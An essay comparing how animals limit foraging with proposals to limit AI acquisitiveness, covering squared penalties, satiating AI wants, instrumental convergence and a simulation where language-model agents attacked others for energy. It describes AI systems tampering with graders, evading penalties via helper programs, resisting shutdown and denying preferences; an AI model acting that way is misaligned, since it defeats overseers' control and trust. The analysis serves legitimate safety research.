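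Suppose a research assistant is meant to find 20 relevant papers without altering any of its user's other files, and its penalty is the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets. It has found 18 papers and can get the last two only by altering five files. Finding the papers would reduce the penalty from 4 to 0, but altering the files would add 25, so the assistant does better to stop at 18. If it instead earned 1 point for each paper and lost 0.1 for each altered file, it would alter the files, and it would keep making such trades as long as every two additional papers required altering fewer than 20 files.

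Squaring the deviations also directs the agent's effort to the need furthest from its target. If one need is 40 units short and another is 10 units short, supplying 10 units to the first raises the reward by 700, while supplying them to the second raises it by only 100. When every aim is close to its target, the agent has little left to gain and can rest. It would also lose little if its operators interrupted it or changed a target, so it would have less reason to resist them than an agent that could always gain by acquiring more.

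These advantages depend on the agent being able to reach its targets. If only 12 relevant papers exist, the assistant is left with a penalty of 64. One more paper would reduce that by 15, to 49, so the assistant would accept a penalty of 9 for altering three files to get it. An impossible target therefore makes an agent with squared penalties more willing to cause harm, because the first steps towards a target reduce the penalty much more than the last ones.

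Money and computing power are harder to fit into this scheme, because they are useful for almost any purpose and have no obvious set point. One suggestion is to make their benefit grow more and more slowly, for example logarithmically. An agent with a benefit of $\ln x$ gains only 0.69 by doubling its money, so it would not move one unit away from a target to do so. But when acquiring money doesn't interfere with its other aims, the agent still gains a little from every further dollar. To make it stop, engineers would also need a cost penalty, so satiation is not enough on its own for resources of this kind.

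A capable agent might also get around its own moderation. If it disliked effort but still gained slightly from being more certain that its task was complete, it could write a second program without that dislike and let it work without limit. A defender of satiation can reply that, before starting the program, the agent would consider how any damage it did would push the agent's other aims away from their targets. This reply works only if the targets cover the kind of damage the program would do.

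### Changing what a trained system wants

In *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge also argues that bounded goals are safer. An agent has much less reason to seek power as a means to its goal if the goal is satisfied once some condition is good enough, and that condition is fairly easy to meet. But Millidge is mainly interested in how animals change their goals so quickly. After a large meal, an animal loses interest in food and turns to something else within minutes, without having to relearn how to behave.

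This is hard to explain on the standard account of reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a policy to one particular reward. If the reward changes, the policy keeps producing the old behaviour until further training corrects it. One solution is to give the policy the animal's internal level as an input, so that it learns to seek food when the level is low and ignore food when the level is high. Keramati and Gutkin's model works this way, but it has to learn from experience how to behave at each level.

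Animals sometimes don't need that experience. Millidge cites experiments in which animals that had always disliked very salty water sought it out as soon as researchers first deprived them of salt. They could not have learned this from reward, because salty water had never been rewarding to them before.

Millidge's explanation is that the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds the values up according to current need. Suppose an animal has learned that going to the pond is worth 8 in water and 1 in food, while going to the orchard is worth 1 in water and 6 in food. When it is hungry, it gives food a weight of 1 and water a weight of 0.2. The orchard is then worth 6.2 and the pond 2.6. After it has eaten, the weights are reversed, and the pond is worth 8.2 and the orchard 2.2. The animal changes direction without learning anything new. (The sums are exact only if its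 later behaviour stays the same, so the new choice may not be the best possible one.)

If AI systems worked like this, engineers could reduce a system's interest in a resource at any time by turning down a single weight, or let a simple control loop do so automatically, as the hypothalamus does for hunger. Millidge takes the brain as proof that such control is possible even over a large and powerful learning system. Linear reinforcement learning provides mathematical support, but only in a restricted class of problems, where combining two policies gives the best policy for a combination of their rewards. Millidge says the evidence that large neural networks behave similarly is speculative.

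One reader of the essay objected that policies can't always be blended, since a driver with reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right should not steer between the two. Another thought that the salt-deprived animals might have imagined how salt would taste and feel. Millidge considers this less likely, because brain regions outside the cortex can produce the response by themselves. If the second reader is right, changing goals quickly requires an agent that can predict the results of its actions, and a few adjustable weights would not be enough.

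Millidge notes that people rarely fight their own satiation, but expects that many would remove it if they could, so that pleasure never faded. An AI system able to modify itself might be able to remove its own satiation.

### Satisfying wants that an AI system already has

The proposals described so far would give a new system wants that can be satisfied. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about systems that have already developed wants nobody intended. Training might, for example, produce a model that cares about getting a high score from whatever program grades its work. The developers could try to train this want away, but they could also satisfy it by giving the model high scores, which takes almost no resources.

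The proposal compares such a want to human hunger. Being hungry doesn't make anyone a bad person, but almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly. The proposal also uses a comparison with dogs to explain why developers might not want to keep a model hungry. A hungry dog works hard for treats as long as the trainer controls the food and can see what the dog is doing. But a hungry dog is less useful than a full one when it is out of sight or someone has spilled a bag of food nearby. Developers who ask a model for safety research they can't fully check are like a trainer who can't see the dog.

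Redwood Research describes a procedure for finding out how much is enough:

1. Choose a task like those the model will do in practice, and a neutral outcome that follows if developers catch it misbehaving, such as an average score.
2. Offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing it wants most, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
3. Adjust the payment until the model is roughly indifferent between the two.
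4. Repeat this for other tasks, and then make the payment in normal use unless the model is caught undermining its developers' control. A small bonus for good work is optional.

The guaranteed score is meant to leave the model with little to gain from cheating. Suppose the model values only its score, which runs from 0 to 1, and expects 0.6 for honest work. Tampering with the grader would earn 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, so tampering is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 60%. With a guaranteed score of 0.99, the chance would have to be above 99%. The guarantee deters tampering less if the model doubts it. If the model thought there was an 80% chance that the developers would keep their promise, it would tamper whenever the chance of success was above about 79%.

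The hardest part of the proposal may be finding out what a model wants. Redwood Research reports an informal trial with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic. The model could choose between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a 90% chance of some other inexpensive thing it wanted. It generally denied having such preferences. In one of two samples it reluctantly chose an option, and in the other it refused. Two conversations can't establish whether the model has such wants. It had also read a draft of the proposal, and its summarised reasoning suggests that it regarded these wants as undesirable, which would give it a reason to deny them. Some wants would also be difficult to test. Developers can offer a different score on every task, but they can't repeatedly offer to store a model permanently and then withdraw the offer.

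A satisfied model might also work less hard. If the desire for a high score kept it trying after its code had failed ten times, removing that desire could make it give up sooner. More training might restore the effort, but it might also make the model harder to satisfy. But a model that no longer sought a high score might stop cheating on tests and do the work its developers intended. Redwood Research recommends measuring the effect before using the method widely.

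The proposal's most serious warning is about models with mixed motives. If 90% of a model's motivation came from wants that are easy to satisfy and 10% from a desire for power, satisfying the easy wants would leave the desire for power to drive its behaviour. The proposal compares this to people under a government who have more time to organise a rebellion once they no longer have to struggle for food. The satisfied wants would still restrain the model somewhat, because it would lose what satisfies them if it were caught. But developers would need good evidence that these wants did not hide worse ones, and Redwood Research does not expect the method to restrain a system far more powerful than its makers.

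Acquisitiveness itself is a poor candidate for satiation. The proposal lists a desire for reward as a means to long-term power among the wants that developers can't satisfy cheaply. Developers can give a high score to a model that wants one for its own sake, but a model that wants resources for some larger aim will have a use for more after each grant, and the grants may even help it pursue that aim.

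## Two views that the analogy fails

Defenders of cost penalties and of satiation both assume that what restrains animals would also restrain an AI system if engineers copied it well enough. Two other views contradict this assumption. On the missing-limits view, training lacks the conditions that make the animal limits work, so a system may acquire too much despite a penalty. On the no-drive view, the system has no animal-like drive for a penalty to restrain.

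### Would modest needs limit a machine?

Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a superintelligence with no rivals would stop at a modest level of resources, such as enough computing power to run its mind and a virtual world. The supposition comes from the fact that people, who usually gather far more than they need to live, do so partly for comfort but largely, he thinks, for status, mates and influence, which depend on a social world. He argues that resources have other uses. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to compute better ways of running the planet or to build stronger defences around it.

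The same paper suggests why an AI might lack the limits found in animals. Bostrom would expect an evolved intelligent alien to have motives concerning food, injury, predators and energy use, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake. Danger and energy use are two of the three costs in Brown's quitting rule, so an agent indifferent to both would lack much of a rodent's reason to leave a seed tray.

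Bostrom concludes in a footnote that discounting the future would not make an agent eventually stop expanding. Suppose each space probe takes 1 unit of resources to launch and brings back 2 units one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a probe launched now is worth 0.8 units. A probe launched 50 steps from now is worth about 0.004 units today, which is still positive because the delay reduces the value of the resources used and the resources returned by the same factor.

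This is a problem for defenders of the cost view who want to use a discount factor in place of a predator. The discount factor worked in the earlier search example because the model received its whole reward at the end, so every extra search reduced the entire reward. An agent that collects rewards as it goes keeps what it has already collected, and discounting alone gives it no reason to stop. An animal is more like the searching model, because it turns stored food into offspring only if it survives.

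Bostrom makes exceptions for agents without cheap technology and for agents with equally powerful rivals, who may already have taken everything within reach. Today's AI systems have no self-reproducing probes, so his argument doesn't show that ordinary costs would fail to restrain them. To show that, a defender of the missing-limits view has to compare a forager's costs with a model's.

### What a forager pays and what a model pays

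| Feature | Foraging animal | Model trained with a cost penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the cost | nobody: it depends on the animal's body and surroundings | engineers, who may set it too low |
| What the cost covers | every movement | only the actions that engineers measure |
| How long it lasts | the animal's whole life | usually until training ends |
| What the payment comes out of | the same stores that food adds to | a score that the model can't spend or run out of |
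| What the worst mistake does | kills the animal | spoils one attempt |
| What limits use | the gut, muscles and loss of heat | the available hardware, which people can add to |

Because of the difference in the second row, a model can avoid penalties for work it still does. Suppose engineers subtract 0.1 for each search and 0.1 each time the model runs a program. A model that writes a program to make fifty searches loses 0.1 instead of 5, unless the engineers also count searches made inside programs. A vole can't do the same, because digging burns energy whether or not anyone counts it.

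The difference matters because an animal can run out of energy. An animal that burns 2 kJ a minute and gathers only 1 will exhaust stores of 600 kJ in ten hours. A model whose penalties exceed its rewards only gets a negative score. Training then makes similar attempts less likely, but the score doesn't prevent the model from making another call.

The consequences of a mistake also differ between animals and models more than the cost view suggests. Danger strongly restrains a well-fed animal because the animal could lose everything it has stored. A model usually starts each attempt with nothing, so after a thousand successes it risks no more than it did on the first attempt. Engineers can imitate predation by ending attempts at random, but the model then loses only what it gained in that attempt.

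Evolution somewhat resembles training, since energetic costs in past generations shaped the habits a mouse is born with. But the mouse also bears these costs during its own life, and it gets thinner if a habit becomes wasteful. A model's restraint would have to persist after the penalty ends, without this correction.

Defenders of the cost view have a good reply to part of this comparison. Engineers often cap the reward for each task, so a right answer earns 1 however much work went into it. In the search example, where each search halves the chance of a wrong answer, the tenth search adds less than 0.001 to the expected reward. Even a penalty of 0.001 per search would stop the model after nine searches. A capped reward therefore makes the exact size of the penalty less important, although some penalty is still necessary.

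Defenders can also point out that deployed systems use computing power and time, which somebody pays for. But this expense restrains a system only if someone notices it and intervenes, or if engineers have designed the system to take it into account. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents built on a language model could reproduce freely. The researchers used only one model, GPT-4o-mini, in that experiment because a growing population would have made the fees for running more models prohibitive. The fees restrained the researchers, but the agents' instructions didn't mention them, and the agents used simulated energy to reproduce.

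### What training selects for

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, argues for the no-drive view, that training doesn't by default produce a survival drive around which everything else is organised. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and every living animal comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Staying alive was a precondition for everything else they did. Training instead adjusts parameters to improve a system's performance on tasks, and engineers choose designs and data for the same purpose. Neither optimises for the system's own persistence.

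He supports this with several differences between organisms and AI systems. An organism has to reproduce, repair itself and exist continuously, whereas engineers can copy an AI system, update it from outside and start it only when they need it. Copies can share what each has learned without any of them having to preserve itself. A dead animal also contributes nothing more to evolution, while a failed attempt in training still provides information for improving the next one.

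Drexler adds in a footnote that rewards in reinforcement learning change a system's parameters and don't add up to a total that the system values. Training a system to win a game doesn't by itself teach it to want to play often, or at all. This strengthens the reply about capped rewards, because a model that gets a reward of 1 for each of a thousand answers has no evident reason to seek out more questions. The point applies less well to an agent trained over long periods on something like total profit, since finding more work would raise its reward. Drexler lists profit maximisation and reinforcement learning with extended interaction among the ways goal-directed behaviour could arise.

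He accepts that the argument for instrumental convergence is correct when its conditions hold, but he thinks many writers forget one condition, that the system acts on final goals. He also argues that his opponents have the heavier burden of proof, since they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs remain steerable. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that danger is inevitable, but the existence of safe designs doesn't settle whether training usually produces acquisitive systems.

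### Wild animals and domestic ones

Drexler compares AI development to breeding domestic animals, and in *The Selfish Machine?* the philosophers Boudry and Friederich develop that comparison further. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argues that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Boudry and Friederich answer that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the more foresight guides it, the less reason there is to expect selfishness. People choose which AI systems to copy, and AI companies have reasons to favour obedient models, just as dog breeders favoured obedient animals.

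In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry extends the argument to instrumental convergence. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it picks winning moves within one game, and it doesn't resist being switched off just before checkmate. Boudry thinks engineers should keep the goals of more capable systems similarly limited, so that a system pursues a goal only while it is running and remains open to new instructions. He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. That rule is itself a penalty for a measured action, so it deters only the resistance that engineers detect, which is the weakness in the second row of the table.

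Boudry concedes that blind selection would make a major difference. If AI systems could copy themselves outside human control, those that gathered resources and avoided shutdown would tend to leave more copies, and he thinks people should probably ban self-replicating systems. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he describes natural selection as a proven way to produce selfish creatures, both in software and in biology. He finds instrumental convergence less convincing, calling it weak and speculative in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

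Domestication is less reassuring about acquisitiveness than about aggression, because domestic animals still get hungry and breeding can make them eat more. Drexler notes that dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors did. Producing more milk requires more food, so breeders who selected for milk indirectly selected for eating more. Language models that search too much because training rewarded accuracy may be a similar case. The comparison is imperfect, since breeders started with animals that were already hungry, but it shows that selection for usefulness can increase consumption without any selection for survival.

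### Language models in a foraging world

Drexler qualifies his own view by noting that language models learn from text by and about people, who value their lives and pursue resources and power. A model can therefore reproduce goal-directed human behaviour when the context calls for it. He calls this the mimicry channel, and argues that such patterns depend on context and are easier to change than a drive that organises the whole system.

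Masumori and Ikegami's simulation is a partial test. They placed agents built on eight language models in a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying put used 1, while each food source provided 50. An agent died when its energy ran out. Depending on the experiment, agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The basic instructions explained these rules but gave no goal.

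An agent using GPT-4.1, alone in its world, gathered nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving at every step would have used only 400. The agent had little reason to stop, even though its behavior looks acquisitive. One food source supplied enough energy for 25 moves, there were no predators, and the agent had nothing else to do. An agent following the quitting rule would also have continued.

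In a later experiment with many agents, once food was plentiful and the population had reached its permitted size, agents using GPT-4.1-mini settled down, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring. The agents' writing did not reliably predict their actions. In one published example, an agent with 343 units of energy writes about optimising its resource gathering, then stays where it is even though several food sources are within two cells.

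Masumori and Ikegami also created two emergencies. In one, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In the other, they told an agent to fetch treasure from the other side of a poisonous area and warned it that entering the area would soon kill it.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was playing a game | Attempted the treasure task despite poison |
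|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

A single survival drive should make an agent both more willing to kill for energy and less willing to enter poison. Only GPT-4o fits that pattern well. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always headed into the poison for the treasure, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, usually gave energy away, and mostly avoided the poison.

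Avoiding the poison may not show a wish to survive, either. Agents that went ahead made only about half as much progress as they did on a safe route, probably because the poison killed them. An agent might have turned back because dying would prevent it from delivering the treasure.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human text, which agrees with Drexler's mimicry channel, but they also describe it as a genuine survival instinct. Part of their evidence is that GPT-4o attacked far less often after they added one sentence saying it was a player in a simulation game. They infer that it had taken the original threat seriously. The change fits Drexler's account at least as well, because he expects learned patterns to depend on context. The original instructions also used the words "die" and "kill", though attacks were about as common in preliminary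 tests with milder words for attacking.

All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If the added sentence had made no difference, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still appear by chance about 8% of the time. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

The results are still a reason to be careful when copying animal limits. An engineer might try to make an agent frugal by giving it an energy budget and telling it that it will die when the budget runs out. With some models, that description might instead prompt the desperate behaviour found in human writing about facing death.

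### From useful to worth pursuing

Even a system that has goals may not gather resources to achieve them. Gallow's agent with randomly drawn desires was biased towards keeping its choices open, but not towards gathering resources. To see where that bias comes from, suppose the agent sees a different prize on each of five days and may take only one. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the five, so there is an 80% chance that it passes up the first prize and waits for a later one.

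Gallow gives a counterexample to the idea that keeping choices open implies staying alive and gathering resources. An agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires tends to choose roulette because it may lead to more choices, even though it also makes the agent more likely to die.

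Gallow and the defenders of convergence also differ over what an agent's desires can be about. The models Gallow criticises treat two plans with the same final result as equally good, but Gallow lets the agent care about how it reaches that result. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might dislike interrupting the calculation to collect more hardware, even if the hardware would help later. In foraging terms, Gallow includes the missed-opportunity cost.

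A weakness of Gallow's argument is that its decision problems include no resources that an agent could build up and spend later, so it is not surprising that they reveal no bias towards building them up. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general reply. He thinks critics such as Gallow have mainly exposed gaps in the arguments for power-seeking, and that there is some truth in the claim that power helps with most goals. For example, an agent with $200 can do everything it could do with $100, so it has a reason to prefer the larger sum if it doesn't have to give up anything more to get it. But whether $200 is better than ten hours of computing time depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no such general goal can rank all of an agent's options, so knowing that power is useful often won't help predict what an agent does. He thinks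 it helps more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that others often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may similarly refuse to sacrifice its other goals for more power.

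Thorstad also criticises a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that uses a counting argument. Suppose a far-sighted agent can either shut down, which leaves it permanently in one state, or enter a room with two states. If rewards are assigned to the three states at random, the best state is in the room two times out of three, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of many connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. With ten such states and the two in the room, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland 83% of the time. If counting states predicts behaviour, engineers could keep agents out of trouble by building a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, counting them doesn't predict its behaviour, and counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

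Thorstad's deeper objection is that training doesn't assign values at random. He gives a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and large negative values to robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those four values, 18 would make one of the crimes the best option. But his upbringing was never likely to shuffle his values that way, so the count doesn't show that he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal.

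The best reply is to accept this objection and consider what training is likely to produce. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in a world with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. The agent became acquisitive without a survival drive or a plan to gain power. Thorstad regards it as a simple system and expects models with broad training to make fewer such mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o about hoarding keys, it replied that this would be counterproductive. But a correct answer about hoarding is weak evidence that a model would act with restraint. Language models have learned to make needless searches even though they could probably explain why such searches are wasteful.

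## Do animals stop because food is costly or because they have enough?

If food became twice as easy to gather, an animal that stops once it has enough would finish in half the time and then do something else. An animal that stops when more food is no longer worth the cost would probably gather more. Ecologists have tested similar predictions since about 1970, when Schoener described two possible foraging strategies. A time minimiser meets a fixed energy need in the least time, and an energy maximiser gathers as much energy as its time allows.

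### Schoener's two strategies

Let $b$ be the energy a forager takes in per minute and $t$ the number of minutes it forages each day. A time minimiser that needs $R$ units of energy a day chooses the smallest $t$ for which $bt \geq R$, so it forages for

$$t = \frac{R}{b}.$$

An energy maximiser makes $bt$ as large as it can. It has at most $T$ minutes in which to forage, and its gut can process at most $K$ units a day, so it forages for

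$$t = \min\left(T, \frac{K}{b}\right).$$

The table applies both formulas to an animal that needs 600 kJ a day, has 600 minutes to forage and can digest 1,800 kJ. For simplicity, it leaves out the energy used to forage.

| Energy taken in per minute | Time minimiser | Energy maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 kJ | 300 minutes, 600 kJ | 600 minutes, 1,200 kJ |
| 4 kJ | 150 minutes, 600 kJ | 450 minutes, 1,800 kJ |
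| 8 kJ | 75 minutes, 600 kJ | 225 minutes, 1,800 kJ |

When food becomes twice as easy to gather, the time minimiser halves its foraging time, while the energy maximiser forages until its gut is full and eats 50% more. When food becomes twice as easy to gather again, both animals halve their foraging time, because the energy maximiser already fills its gut. To tell them apart, an observer therefore needs to know how much an animal eats as well as how long it forages.

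Neither strategy exactly fits the cost view or the satiation view. The time minimiser resembles an animal with a set point, since it always takes 600 kJ. But it stops there because further foraging would take time from mating, caring for young or hiding from predators, which is a missed-opportunity cost. The energy maximiser stops at a hard limit, when the day ends or its gut is full. Evidence that animals maximise energy therefore counts against a low set point, but it doesn't show that costs restrain them.

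### Fourteen herbivores in Montana

The broadest test is in *Optimal foraging and community structure* (Belovsky 1986), which covers 14 species of plant-eaters at the National Bison Range in Montana, from a 0.2 g grasshopper to bison weighing over 600 kg. For each species, Belovsky worked out how quickly it cropped grasses and broadleaved plants, how much of its gut each food filled and how much energy each supplied. He used linear programming, a method for finding the best mix within fixed limits, to calculate the diet that each foraging strategy would produce.

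Cottontail rabbits show how those diets can differ. In 1978 a rabbit took 0.38 minutes to crop a gram of broadleaved plants (dry weight) and 1.61 minutes to crop a gram of grass. A time minimiser would eat only broadleaved plants and meet its energy need in about 20 minutes. An energy maximiser would get less energy than it could from that diet, because broadleaved plants are watery and would fill its gut for the day in 90 minutes, leaving 146 minutes of feeding time unused. Grass is slower to crop but provides more energy for the space it takes up, so the energy maximiser should replace some of the broadleaved plants with grass until it uses all its gut capacity and feeding time. With Belovsky's figures, the best diet for an energy maximiser is about 38% grass, and the rabbits' actual diet was 35% grass.

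In 1980, a wetter year, rabbits could crop grass more than twice as fast. A rabbit maximising energy would now have eaten 84% grass, while one minimising time would still have eaten none. The rabbits' actual diet was 80% grass. Marmots also moved from 12% grass to 42%, close to the 45% predicted by energy maximisation. Both changes are hard to explain if the animals were minimising time.

Across the 14 species, energy maximisation accounted for 99% of the variation in diet and time minimisation for 50%. No species' diet differed significantly from the energy-maximising prediction, but 12 differed from the time-minimising one. Bison were one of the two species whose diet fitted both predictions, because they would eat grass under either strategy. But Belovsky's figures imply that a bison could meet its energy need with about an hour of cropping a day, and the bison he observed cropped for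 almost three hours.

These results are good evidence about what the animals chose to eat, but weaker evidence about why they stopped. The model needs a maximum feeding time for each species, and Belovsky used the time he had seen the animals spend feeding, so a good fit shows that they used that time well but not what ended it. He justified using observed times with a separate model of how long animals could feed without overheating, which agreed well with observed feeding times in five of the species. All 14 species also fed less on hotter summer days. If overheating ended their feeding, they stopped because of a cost or a physical limit, not because they had enough. But Belovsky allows that predators or the care of young might also have shortened feeding times, in which case the two strategies would be "endpoints of a continuum" rather than strict alternatives.

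Cougars later colonised the same range, which made it possible to test the effect of danger. Choate, Belovsky and Wolfe (2010), in *Cougar presence influences diet optimization in ungulate prey*, repeated the analysis for elk and two species of deer. None of the three became a time minimiser. Elk, the largest and least vulnerable, still chose an energy-maximising diet for the feeding time they had left, while the diets of the deer fell between the two predictions. All three lost between 5% and 38% of their daily surplus energy.

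This supports the cost view more directly than the original study does, because when feeding became more dangerous, the animals gave up energy they could have used. An animal eating to a fixed set point would have made up the loss if it could. The comparison is between years, though, so other changes on the range could have contributed.

### Bison that saved time and beavers that did not

Bergman and colleagues (2001), in *Ungulate foraging strategies*, reached the opposite conclusion about wood bison. The bison ate sedge, a grass-like marsh plant. Short sedge is easier to digest than tall sedge but slower to crop, because each mouthful is smaller. Feeding trials and a model of these two limits predicted that a bison would gain the most energy per day from patches with 10 g of sedge per square metre, but would meet its energy need in the least time from patches with 279 g.

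The researchers then mowed stands of sedge at different times to create a mosaic of short and tall patches. The bison avoided patches with less than 120 g per square metre and strongly preferred those with 156 g and especially 219 g. Bergman and colleagues concluded that the bison were time minimisers. However, both preferred densities were below 279 g, so the bison may have given some weight to energy as well.

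Free-ranging bison behaved differently. Bergman (2000), in *Behavioural responses to resource availability by northern ungulates*, the thesis behind the paper, found that their use of larger patches was related to how digestible the sedge was, not to how quickly they could crop it. In the smallest patches they even favoured sedge that was slower to crop. (The thesis abstract swaps the 10 g and 279 g predictions; tall sedge must be the time minimiser's choice, because it is quicker to crop.) The mosaic experiment controlled the food better, but it may not represent how bison feed across a whole landscape.

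*Linking time budgets to habitat quality suggests that beavers (Castor canadensis) are energy maximizers* (Gallant, Léger and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the example in which food becomes easier to gather. The researchers watched 27 beavers at seven ponds in New Brunswick. The best pond had about 50 times as many stems of the beavers' preferred trees and shrubs per square metre as the worst. Time minimisers should have foraged longer at the poor ponds, but the beavers spent about the same share of their time foraging at every pond.

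The evidence for no difference is not very strong. Gallant and colleagues had 47 usable observation sessions, and a statistical model that included the density of preferred plants fitted almost as well as the best one, which included only the time of year. The beavers also foraged for only 18% of the time they were watched, even though the researchers chose the hours when beavers are most active. Something other than the food supply must have limited their foraging. Gallant and colleagues suggest the upkeep of dams and lodges and reactions to danger, which a defender of the cost view would count as costs.

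They also expected an energy-maximising beaver to eat until it was full in any habitat, though it could keep cutting food to store. Such a beaver stops eating because it has had enough, so energy maximisation and satiation are hardly competing explanations here.

### Why the strategies look alike

A time minimiser, which tries to meet a fixed energy need as quickly as possible, and an energy maximiser, which tries to gain as much as it can, should often behave the same way while feeding. If a forager gains $b$ units of energy per minute and uses $c$, it meets a net need of $R$ in $R/(b-c)$ minutes, and in a fixed time $T$ it makes a net gain of $(b-c)T$. Raising $b-c$ shortens the time needed and increases the gain, so a time minimiser and an energy maximiser short of time should choose the same food and the same way of getting it. *To minimize foraging time, use high‐efficiency, energy‐expensive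 search and capture methods* (Norberg, 2021) treats minimising daily foraging time and maximising the net rate of gain as equivalent. The marginal value theorem also fits either kind of forager.

This complicates the wood bison result. A bison trying to gain as much energy as possible in only a few hours of feeding would also have done well to choose tall sedge. Patch choice distinguishes the strategies only if digestion, rather than feeding time, limits the bison's daily energy gain.

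Rest is also ambiguous evidence that an animal has had enough. Hummingbirds spend much of the day sitting still. *Hummingbird Foraging Bouts* (Ehrlich, Dobkin and Wheye, 1988) explains that a resting bird may be waiting for its crop, the pouch where it holds nectar, to empty enough for another meal. Such a bird could be taking in energy as fast as it can digest it.

The time an animal spends in a place can be just as misleading. An energy maximiser might stay a long time because the food is good, whereas a time minimiser might stay because the food is so poor that it takes hours to get enough. *Inference from habitat-selection analysis depends on foraging strategies* (Dussault, Fortin and Bastille-Rousseau, 2010) raises this problem for biologists who study which habitats animals prefer.

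Nobody can observe an animal's set point directly. Belovsky assumed that an animal needed twice its resting energy use, enough to survive and to replace itself with one surviving offspring. If a marmot were trying to reach the weight it needed for hibernation, it might eat far more than that in summer and still stop at a target. Belovsky's results are much stronger evidence against a set point near the bare minimum than against a high one.

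### Energy per minute or energy per unit spent

Some foragers often seem to come closer to maximising efficiency, the energy gained for each unit spent, than energy gained per minute. In *Time and energy constraints and the relationships between currencies in foraging theory*, Ydenberg, Welham and colleagues (1994) asked why. Early theorists had rejected efficiency as a currency because the more efficient option can yield less energy overall. Spending 1 joule to gain 2 is more efficient than spending 3 to gain 5, but it leaves the animal with a net gain of 1 joule instead of 2. Yet honeybees collecting nectar, and black terns and Lapland longspurs feeding their young, matched the predictions of efficiency better than those of rate of gain.

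Ydenberg and colleagues assume that an animal feeding itself maximises its net gain over the whole day. If the gut limits its intake to $K$, it forages for $K/b$ minutes and uses $cK/b$ units of energy, so its net gain is

$$G = K\left(1 - \frac{c}{b}\right).$$

This net gain is greatest when the animal is as efficient as possible. If time runs out first, the net gain is $(b-c)T$, and the animal should maximise its net rate instead. The table compares two ways of foraging in a 600-minute day.

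| Method | Gained per minute | Used per minute | Net gain if the gut can process 1,000 kJ | Net gain if only time is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 kJ | 1 kJ | 500 kJ | 600 kJ |
| Fast | 5 kJ | 3 kJ | 400 kJ | 1,200 kJ |

When digestion limits how much an animal can eat, foraging faster fills its gut sooner but uses more energy. This limit can therefore lead an animal to save energy while foraging, even if it would benefit from every extra kilojoule.

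The honeybees, terns and longspurs were gathering food for others, which Ydenberg and colleagues call provisioning. A parent bird can deliver more than it could eat, but it must also feed itself to replace the energy it uses. Suppose it burns $c$ units per minute while delivering food, and gains a net $s$ units per minute while feeding itself. Each minute of delivery then requires another $c/s$ minutes of self-feeding. If it delivers $b$ units per minute, its total delivery in a day of $T$ minutes is

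$$B = \frac{bT}{1 + c/s}.$$

A parent might deliver 2 kJ per minute by flying slowly, using 1 kJ, or 3 kJ per minute by flying fast, using 2 kJ. If it regains only 0.5 kJ per minute when feeding itself, then over 600 minutes of delivering and self-feeding it delivers 400 kJ by flying slowly and 360 kJ by flying fast. If it regains 4 kJ per minute, it delivers 960 kJ by flying slowly and 1,200 kJ by flying fast. The best speed depends on how easily the parent can feed itself, even though the food for the chicks is the same.

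Provisioning, or gathering food for others, helps separate the cost view from the satiation view because the forager's own appetite does not explain how much it gathers. In one of the experiments, honeybees collecting nectar for their colony flew home before their crops were full. Satiation is unlikely to explain this, but the bees' behaviour matched a calculation of the energy used in foraging. However, this evidence covers only single trips, and a bee that returns with a small load can go out for another.

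An AI system that gathers information for a user is more like a bird collecting food for its chicks than one feeding itself, because it does not consume what it gathers. A defender of the satiation view could answer that the limit should then come from the user, just as chicks can eat only so much. Ydenberg and colleagues note that their model could include such a limit but leave it out for simplicity.

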